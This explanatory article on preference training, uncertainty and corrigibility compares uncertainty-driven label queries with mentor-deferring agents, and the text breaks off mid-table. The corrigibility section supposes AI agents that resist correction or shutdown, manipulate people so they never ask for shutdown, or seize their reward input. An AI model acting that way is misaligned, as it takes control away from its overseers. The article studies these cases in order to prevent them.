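# Uncertainty-driven human queries in preference training as a form of deference to human oversight

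## Preference training, uncertainty and deference

Preference training is a family of methods for fitting a language model to human judgments of its output. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the language model toward responses the second model scores highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labels cost money, so some developers collect them for the comparisons where the second model's predictions are least certain.

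That practice resembles an idea from AI safety theory, in which an agent hands a decision to a trusted human, called its mentor, when it is too uncertain to decide alone. How close the resemblance is depends on which part of the training system is uncertain, and about what.

### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The method came from earlier work on summarizing text and continuing it in a given style, and its three stages are still standard. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

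Suppose someone asks the tuned model whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and we sample two responses. One is four paragraphs about kidneys and drug classes, and the other recommends taking paracetamol and talking to the pharmacist. A labeler, the person who judges which response is better, reads both and picks the long one. That choice is one comparison. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. They did this for about 33,000 prompts.

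Training needs numbers, and a choice between two texts isn't one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the probability that a labeler picks one response over the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

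The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Only the gap affects the prediction, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to the ibuprofen question would leave the predicted choices unchanged. A single reward therefore has meaning only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt.

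Nobody can observe $r^*$. The pipeline therefore trains a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a tuned language model by removing its last layer and training it to produce a score. Training adjusts the weights $\phi$ to make this loss small, on average over all comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

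Here $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose and $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected. The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one.

The last stage trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy: a rule for picking actions, where an action is a response. The objective is reward minus a penalty for straying from where the policy began:

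$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $x$ is a prompt drawn from it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training, with adjustable weights $\theta$; $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to $x$.
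- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, taken over prompts and over the responses that the policy produces.
- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies match.
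- $\beta$ sets the price of departure.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for the penalty, that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it learned from. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) puts the best values of $\beta$ for InstructGPT at around 0.01 to 0.02.

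For any fixed reward $r$ the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by reward. At $\beta = 0.02$, a lead of a tenth of a point in reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^5$, or about 150.

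Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this solution to express the reward in terms of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels $Z(x)$, so the labelers' choices can train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The reference policy remains in the formula and, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, implicitly carries the KL constraint. DPO has become a standard alternative for open-weight models, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

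People take part in only some stages of preference training. Ouyang and colleagues ran the reinforcement-learning stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model to score every response instead. Developers can afterwards ask labelers to compare responses from the newer policy, fit a new reward model and train again. Li and Yan call this arrangement online, and report that most implementations are offline, meaning that developers collect comparisons only once. Choosing comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty requires going back to the labelers at least once, because developers need a first set of labels to fit the reward model before they can measure its uncertainty.

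### Two ways of being unsure

If the reward model gives the two ibuprofen responses the same score, the Bradley-Terry probability is 50%. That figure could have either of two different causes.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and, unlike the first kind, can be reduced with more data. Its example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin toss, whose outcome is uncertain however much one knows about the coin. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", which may also be a 50–50 guess but can be looked up.

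Labeling produces both kinds of uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example that fits the aleatoric kind, in which one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. If labelers split evenly over the four paragraphs on kidneys, a thousand more labels will measure the split more precisely but won't change it. Asking the same question in Swahili could add epistemic uncertainty. The InstructGPT prompts were over 96% English, so a reward model trained on them would have had little basis for ranking two Swahili responses, even where every Swahili-speaking labeler would choose the same one. A modest number of Swahili comparisons could resolve that uncertainty.

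The predicted probability alone doesn't separate these cases. In the usual statistical reading, set out in *RewardUQ* (2026), the Bradley-Terry formula treats each label as the toss of a weighted coin. The randomness of the toss is aleatoric, and any remaining doubt about the reward model's scores is epistemic. One can estimate the epistemic part by training several networks on the same task and measuring how far their outputs diverge. Estimating the aleatoric part calls for several people's judgments of the same item. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures both and keeps them separate. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets with several labelers per comparison.

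Without repeated labels of the same comparison, it can be hard to tell even roughly whether more labels would improve a reward model. In InstructGPT, labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6%. The agreement rate doesn't show whether more labels would have helped, because that depends on how the disagreement was spread across comparisons. If a little under half of the comparisons were unanimous and the rest were pure coin-flips, no predictor could beat 72.6%, and the reward models had almost no room to improve at predicting the labelers they were trained on. If every comparison instead divided the labelers in the same proportion, the split would be about 84 to 16, and an ideal predictor would be right 84% of the time, about eleven points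 above 72.4%. Both calculations treat labelers as interchangeable.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can also move. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the information the learner has, and that an extra feature can separate cases that used to overlap. For example, some of the labelers' apparently random disagreement about the ibuprofen question may become predictable if the reward model is told whether a nurse or a worried patient asked it, but not if it is only given more labels without that information.

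### Corrigibility and obedience

The word for an AI system that accepts correction is corrigible. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the definition that later work starts from. An agent is corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they require at least the following of it:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
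2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to report the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

They thought this needed a definition because, by default, an agent that maximizes some measure of success has a reason to resist anyone who would change its goal. It will usually score better on that measure if it keeps running with its goal unchanged. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, applies this point to training, where a partly learned goal can give an AI an incentive to avoid the updates that would complete its learning.

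Ordinary obedience covers much less. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define an obedient system as one that shuts down with probability one whenever the human requests it. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. Such a chatbot could be perfectly obedient and still leave the person without control, by steering the conversation so that they never asked it to stop.

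To close the gap, Carey and Everitt add two conditions. The agent must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given the available information, letting the agent continue would be worse. The agent must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down must not leave the human worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. Without the caution condition, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. All these conditions together are still weaker than the 2015 definition. An agent could satisfy them and still manipulate people about matters other than shutdown, provided it did enough good to make up for the harm. The conditions also describe only behavior, whereas Soares and colleagues wrote about what an agent "attempts". Carey and Everitt consider this partly an advantage, because testing behavior doesn't require access to the agent's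 internals.

Obedience concerns what a system does after it receives an instruction. Corrigibility also covers the time before the instruction, when the person needs accurate information and a working shutdown button, and the time after, when the next version of the system has to respond to the same button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent, because a system can respond to every human intervention and still produce bad outcomes.

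Uncertainty about what to maximize also does not make an agent corrigible by itself. Soares and colleagues considered this approach and rejected it as a solution. Their deliberately crude example is an agent built to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but they would still expect it to resist programmers who tried to stop it from drugging people.

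### The parties to a query

A training pipeline keeps separate several things that phrases like "the model asks a human when it is unsure" combine. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, describe a typical loop for choosing which comparisons people label. The loop first generates a pool of unlabeled pairs. A scoring rule, often called an acquisition function, then ranks candidates using the current reward model, and the best-ranked ones that fit the budget go to human annotators. Their answers are added to the dataset, the reward model is trained again, and the loop repeats.

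In a preference-training run of this kind, the policy generates the responses, the reward model scores them and usually supplies the uncertainty estimate, and the labeler chooses between two texts. The request for a human judgment comes from the pipeline, meaning the code around these models and the engineers who wrote it and set the budget. The policy does not decide whether to consult a person. DPO has no separate reward model, and a developer who wants an uncertainty estimate may compute it from the policy's own probabilities, but the pipeline still issues the query.

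In the simpler case of a mentor-deferring agent, the agent that must act is also the one whose uncertainty triggers the handover, and the mentor's choice becomes the action. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention that an uncertain learner that doesn't have to answer immediately can refuse or delay the decision, or it can try to reduce its uncertainty, as in active learning, where the learner picks which examples to have labeled. Handing a decision to a mentor looks like refusal, whereas selecting comparisons for labelers is active learning. Do the training procedures still do what the mentor-deferring agent does, in some or all of the ways that matter for human oversight?

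The trained policy, which is what users interact with, may not defer to people in the same way. It had no part in the thousands of labeling decisions made during training. It may have learned to turn to people when it is unsure, or the deference may have been a feature of the training procedure only.

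## How a pessimistic agent decides to defer to a mentor

To compare a training pipeline with a mentor-deferring agent, we need an exact definition of the agent. Cohen and Hutter (2020) provide one in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* and prove several results about the agent. It is a reinforcement learner, which means it receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Cohen and Hutter wanted it to avoid disasters that its designers had not foreseen, because nobody can list every bad outcome in a complicated environment and forbid each one in code.

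### A policy with the best worst case

The agent is uncertain about the world it acts in, so it starts with a possibly infinite list $\mathcal{M}$ of world-models. Each world-model $\nu$ is a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards will follow an action, given everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each model a starting weight $w(\nu)$, and these weights sum to one. It then updates them by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight toward the models that better predicted the observations and rewards.

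The value of a policy $\pi$ in a world-model $\nu$ is the discounted average reward that the policy would earn there:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, between 0 and 1. The discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a policy that earns 0.6 at every step has a value of 0.6.

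An ordinary Bayesian agent would average each policy's value over all the world-models, by weight. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead ranks the models by weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 0.95. The resulting set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ contains the models that the agent takes seriously at step $t$. For each policy the agent finds the lowest value that any model in the set assigns to it, and then it follows the policy whose lowest value is highest:

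$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

The agent's pessimistic value, $Y_t$, is the value that this policy achieves in its worst case. Once a model is in the set, its weight no longer matters, so a model with a weight of 0.06 can rule out an action as effectively as one with a weight of 0.6.

### The query rule

An agent like this rarely tries anything new, because new actions usually have some plausible bad ending. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, which may be a human or a known-safe policy. The agent keeps a second set of weights over mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor picks actions. It updates these weights only on steps where the mentor acted. At every step it then does the following:

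1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their current weights.
2. It computes $X_t$, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
3. It draws a positive random number $Z_t$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
4. If $X_t > Y_t + Z_t$, or if $Y_t = 0$, the mentor picks the action. Otherwise the agent acts on its own pessimistic policy.

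Suppose there are two world-models. They agree about a familiar action and disagree about a novel one:

| World-model | Weight | Familiar action | Novel action | Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent has only these two actions and the mentor has an option better than either.

With $\beta = 0.95$, model A's weight isn't enough, so the set also includes model B. The novel action then has a worst case of 0 and the familiar one a worst case of 0.6, so the agent prefers the familiar action and $Y_t = 0.6$. The mentor is worth 0.8 whichever model the agent draws, so the agent defers if the noise is below 0.2, which happens with probability 0.1. With $\beta = 0.85$, model A's weight is enough, and the novel action has a pessimistic value of 0.9. This exceeds the mentor's 0.8, so the agent takes the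 novel action and never defers, even though by its own weights there is a one in ten chance that the action is worth nothing.

The agent's beliefs were the same in both cases. If we keep $\beta$ at 0.95 and lower the mentor's value to 0.5, its uncertainty also stays the same, but the agent never defers. Whether it queries the mentor depends on a comparison of two values, and uncertainty matters only through its effect on them.

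The simplification hides the fact that Cohen and Hutter let the agent consider every deterministic policy, including one that copies the mentor. If a predictable mentor's actions were worth 0.8 in every plausible world, the agent could take those actions itself and would have no reason to ask. So in a revised example, the mentor chooses from the same two actions, $\beta$ stays at 0.95, and the agent is sure that the mentor would take the novel one. Nine times in ten the agent draws model A, where the mentor's choice is worth 0.9. The gap is 0.3, so the agent defers with probability 0.15. One time in ten it draws model B, where the mentor's choice is worth nothing, and it doesn't defer. Overall it asks 13.5% of the time. If it is sure instead that the mentor would take the familiar action, it never asks.

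Some uncertainty is still necessary. The comparison would never lead an agent certain of a single world-model to defer, since its own best policy in that world is worth at least as much as the mentor's. A query is a way of exploring. The mentor tries the action that the agent was too cautious to try, and the agent sees the reward. If the reward is what model A predicted, model B loses weight and the agent may take the novel action itself next time.

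The noise must sometimes fall arbitrarily close to zero, so that even a small advantage for the mentor occasionally leads to a query, and it must sometimes exceed 1, so that even a large advantage occasionally leaves the agent to act alone. With uniform noise between 0 and 2, the comparison by itself can't cause a query more than half the time. When $Y_t = 0$, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition, the agent always defers. This would happen in the example if a third plausible model made the familiar action worthless too, so that every option had a plausible outcome with no reward.

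Cohen and Hutter describe earlier "ask for help" algorithms as mostly querying a mentor under some form of uncertainty and depending on the mentor to avoid danger. In their own design, pessimism makes the agent cautious, and the mentor is there to keep the agent's performance from falling below a certain level.

### What the agent is guaranteed to do

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is on the agent's list of world-models, that the mentor's real policy is on its list of mentor-models, and that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some fixed positive amount. The first assumption is mild in principle, because the list can include every world that a computer program could simulate, but it makes the agent impossible to run. Their algorithm approximates the agent by enumerating every possible future up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of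 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, and with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about $10^{414}$ futures to check.

Under these assumptions, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, with probability 1. Suppose instead that the mentor's policy kept outperforming the agent's by a fixed margin. The weights of the true world-model and the true mentor-model do not approach zero, so the agent would keep drawing that pair and deferring with at least some minimum probability. It would eventually see enough of the mentor's actions for every model in its top set to predict their results correctly. The pessimistic value of copying the mentor would then be close to its true value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, it would do about as well as the mentor, which contradicts the supposition.

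The probability of a query also goes to zero, because it is roughly the probability that the mentor could do much better than the agent. Neither result includes a convergence rate. Cohen and Hutter note that no finite bound on lost reward is possible in environments this general, because some contain traps the agent can't leave.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event. With probability at least

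$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, at any point in its life. If $E$ does happen, the mentor took the action that brought it about. Here $\mu$ is the true world-model, $w(\mu)$ is its starting weight and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even know what it is. The theorem does require the list of world-models to include everything computable within certain limits of time and memory, and it must be possible to check whether $E$ has happened within related limits.

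The proof uses a pessimistic copy of the true world $\mu$. This world-model, $\mu_E$, is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero.

- As long as $E$ has not happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions. No evidence can separate them, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, which is $c_E$.
- The true model's weight can fall through bad luck, but the probability that it ever falls to a fraction $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. With $\beta$ close enough to 1, then, $\mu_E$ probably stays in the top set.
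- While $\mu_E$ is in the set, any policy whose next action causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. If the agent has a policy with a positive worst case, it prefers that one. If it has none, the zero condition holds and the mentor decides.

The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of $\mu_E$. If that weight is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor choose the actions for a long initial period could raise the true model's weight and so relax the requirement. But this would not change the ratio $c_E$, because $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ predict that period equally well.

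A high $\beta$ has drawbacks. In a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and would almost certainly be less likely to outperform its mentor, though he had not tried to prove the second point. He was also unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to trust. *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes the extreme case, in which the agent can't act because every action could plausibly end badly. More data would help by showing that some actions are fine.

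### Where the agent departs from its mentor

Even a very pessimistic agent can behave differently from its mentor, as an example from Cohen and Hutter shows. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. However high $\beta$ is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, and an observer running a statistical test on its choices would eventually become 99% certain that they did not come from a fair coin.

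If $\beta$ is high enough, and one can compute which actions the mentor would never take, the agent probably never takes those actions either. It may take the other actions more or less often than the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter consider this an advantage, since a system that only imitated its mentor couldn't improve on the mentor.

The example also shows how narrow the safety theorem is. Let $E$ be the moment when the observer reaches 99% certainty. That moment arrives with probability 1, yet for high $\beta$ the agent probably doesn't take the action that causes it. The mentor must therefore usually make the final flip, after the agent's own choices have brought the count one flip short of the threshold. The guarantee covers only the last step of a disaster, not the earlier actions that made that step possible. Trusting the mentor therefore means trusting it in situations that the agent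 has created and that the mentor might never have reached by itself.

Pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with the people who reward it. Cohen and Hutter consider an operator who types in the agent's reward at a keyboard. Under one world-model, the reward is whatever gets typed, so seizing the keyboard would yield a high reward. Under another, the reward is how satisfied the operator is. A purely Bayesian agent would gain from seizing the keyboard once to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both models seriously would value this experiment no higher than its value under the second model, which is presumably very low. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and warn against relying on it.

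Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an ordinary Bayesian agent cautious by changing which rewards it believes are possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward could be as low as some large negative number $-L$. After a long run of high rewards, it has much to lose from any new scheme that might lead to such a low reward. If model B in the example above predicted $-L$ for the novel action, that action's average value would be $0.81 - 0.1L$, which is below the familiar action's 0.6 once $L$ exceeds 2.1. Their deferral rule is also simpler, since the agent hands control to a safe mentor whenever the predicted value drops below a fixed threshold.

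### An imitator that asks with the probability left over

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies similar caution to an agent that has no reward and whose task is to imitate a demonstrator. The agent is uncertain about the demonstrator's policy, and it keeps a weight for each model in a list of demonstrator models.

It first decides which of these models to take seriously. A model qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the first two models qualify, and the third doesn't because 0.1 is less than a fifth of the total. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any qualifying model gives it:

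$$\pi^i(a \mid h_{<t}) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi'(a \mid h_{<t}), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \pi^i(a \mid h_{<t})$$

These probabilities usually add up to less than one. The remainder, $\theta$, is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one model gives two actions the probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and another gives them (0.4, 0.6). The minimums are (0.4, 0.3), so the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.4, the second with probability 0.3, and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3. If both models assigned (0.5, 0.5), the minimums would add up to one and the imitator would never query, even though it couldn't predict the demonstrator's choice better than chance. The queries therefore come from epistemic uncertainty, which is disagreement between the models, and not from the aleatoric uncertainty that remains when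 the models agree that the demonstrator acts at random.

Taking the minimum also makes the imitator safer. As long as the true demonstrator model is among those that qualify, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When the steps where it asks are included, an action's total probability is at most $1+\theta$ times its probability under the demonstrator. If the demonstrator's true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3), the second action has a total probability of $0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.39$, which is exactly 1.3 times 0.3.

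Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model keeps qualifying forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is its starting weight. They also bound the queries. The cubes of all the query probabilities over the imitator's whole life have an expected sum of at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\big(24\,w(\pi^d)^{-1} + 12\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The imitator may ask infinitely often, but less and less frequently. The bound is finite and also enormous. With two actions, a starting weight of one in a thousand and $\alpha = 0.00001$, it is about $5 \times 10^{19}$.

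In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than that. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurant features for three clients, each of whom would quit if convinced that the choices didn't follow their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which would on average involve a client request, it asked for help an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

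The theorems assume that the list includes the true demonstrator's policy, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic, and that $\alpha$ is well chosen, though they have no general method for choosing it. Two further results also assume that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If the true model keeps qualifying, the KL divergence of the imitator's whole history from the demonstrator's grows more slowly than the number of steps. This divergence has the same direction as the penalty in preference training, where such an imitator could in principle serve as the reference policy. An event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator also stays unlikely under the imitator, but this bound is weak, since squaring an already tiny probability under the demonstrator lowers the bound for the imitator only about eightfold.

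### Asking where mistakes are permanent

Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with the mentor from whatever situation the agent has reached. An agent that had already ruined everything would pass this test, because the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* and use a stricter test. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let them act separately, and measure the agent's regret, which is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. No learner can keep regret low without help or other assumptions, because it may face two untried actions, one leading to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward, with no way to tell them apart.

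Their agent asks the mentor for help when a situation is unfamiliar. It represents each situation as $n$ numbers, so it can measure the distance between any two. An ordinary learning algorithm first proposes an action. The agent then looks at earlier situations where it asked because they were unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If the nearest one is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

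The agent also asks the mentor at random, with a low probability that doesn't depend on how familiar the situation is. If it asks in a familiar situation, it still carries out its own proposed action and uses the mentor's answer only to train the learning algorithm. The answer determines the agent's action only in unfamiliar situations.

The proof rests on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization: what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the added risk is at most a constant $L$ times the distance. Each mistake in a familiar situation therefore adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon$. They choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that this risk, multiplied by the expected number of mistakes, goes to zero as the time horizon $T$ grows, and large enough that the agent doesn't find every situation unfamiliar. Both the regret and the number of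 queries then grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

This growth is slower than $T$, so average regret and queries per step both go to zero. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee where mistakes can be permanent and the number of possible situations is infinite. For large $n$, though, the growth is only barely slower than $T$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps gives about 32,000 queries when $n = 1$ and about 530,000 when $n = 10$. The agent must also measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no one has built one. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

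Like the pessimistic agent, a 2019 agent by Vanessa Kosoy asks a mentor where mistakes can be permanent. Kosoy's guarantee is stronger in one way, because her agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But the guarantee assumes a finite number of situations, and its regret bound grows in proportion to that number.

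In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the agent has no mentor to ask, so it abstains from acting when an input is unfamiliar. It can learn safely near what it already knows. But if every input is far from familiar ground, it has no safe way to explore, and no algorithm can keep its regret growing more slowly than time. A mentor, if one is available, can make the first move into unfamiliar territory, though the paper notes that a capable mentor may be too expensive to provide at scale.

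### Five questions for any candidate

These agents ask under different conditions, so no single trigger defines deference to a mentor. Anyone who claims that another procedure defers to a mentor should be able to answer five questions about it.

1. Who is uncertain? In the designs with a mentor, it is the agent that has to act. A separate component could do the asking, but then the acting system might be overconfident and nothing in its own behavior would show it.
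2. What is it uncertain about? The pessimistic agent is uncertain about the consequences of actions, and the imitator about what the demonstrator would do. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't estimate a probability at all and only checks how far it is from familiar ground.
3. Does the query come before the action? If a mistake can be permanent, an answer that arrives afterwards is too late for the case that prompted it.
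4. What does the answer do? It may become the action, it may become data for later decisions, or it may do both. The random queries of Plaut and colleagues' agent provide only data when the situation is familiar.
5. Does the rule last for the agent's life? All of these agents apply their query rule at every step, with no separate deployment phase in which it is switched off. They ask less and less often, which may or may not mean that they defer less, but a situation strange enough to revive the doubt can still lead to a query after a million quiet steps.

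## How training pipelines choose which comparisons humans label

Labeling comparisons takes a lot of human time. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimates that 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes each. The simplest pipeline picks comparisons at random. Active preference learning instead picks the comparisons whose labels are expected to improve the model most.

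### One round of active preference learning

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a version of Google's Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters in rounds of 64 prompts. A round of their most efficient method has five steps:

1. Generate candidates. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which can form 120 different pairs. To keep the responses varied, the policy draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from the five it rates most probable.
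2. Estimate uncertainty. The reward model comes in 100 variants. For each pair, every variant predicts the probability that a labeler would choose one response over the other.
3. Rank the pairs. The acquisition function is the variance of the 100 predictions. For each prompt, the pipeline takes the pair with the highest variance.
4. Collect labels. The labeler compares the two responses in each of the 64 selected pairs.
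5. Refit. The pipeline updates the reward model on the new labels and then updates the policy using the reward model's scores. The next round starts with the updated policy and new prompts.

The 100 variants share the large network that processes the prompt and response. They differ only in small networks on top, which add less than 5% to the model's size. Each variant has one small network with fixed random weights and another that learns from the labels. Training makes the variants' predictions more similar where labels are plentiful, while the fixed random weights keep them different elsewhere.

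Asghari and colleagues give an example of the pairs that uncertainty-driven selection favors. One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the highest variance was "positive" against "Neutral." The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and the reward model would learn almost nothing from a label for it.

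In this design every prompt produces exactly one query, however certain the reward model is. Uncertainty only determines which two responses the labeler sees. Other pipelines also choose among prompts. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs, and sends 50 for labeling. The other 2,950 go unlabeled, though some pipelines give such leftovers to a machine labeler. The number of queries is still fixed in advance, so the labeler would get 50 comparisons even if the reward model became twice as uncertain about everything.

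The refitting step also varies. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) train the language model directly on the labels, using direct preference optimization. After each batch, they reset the model to its starting weights and retrain it on all the labels collected so far. This takes more computation, which they assume is less expensive than labels.

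### What the scores measure

Suppose a pipeline has an ensemble of three reward models, all trained for the same task, and can send one of three pairs to a human for labeling.

- The ibuprofen pair is the long answer about kidneys against the short one that recommends paracetamol. Labelers divide evenly over it.
- The Swahili pair contains two answers in a language that the reward models have hardly seen.
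- The citation pair sets a polished answer with an invented reference against a plain, correct one. All three models strongly favor the polished answer, but labelers who check the reference would choose the plain one.

| Pair | Predicted probability that labelers choose the first response | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Swahili | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.35 bits |
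| Citation | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0 |

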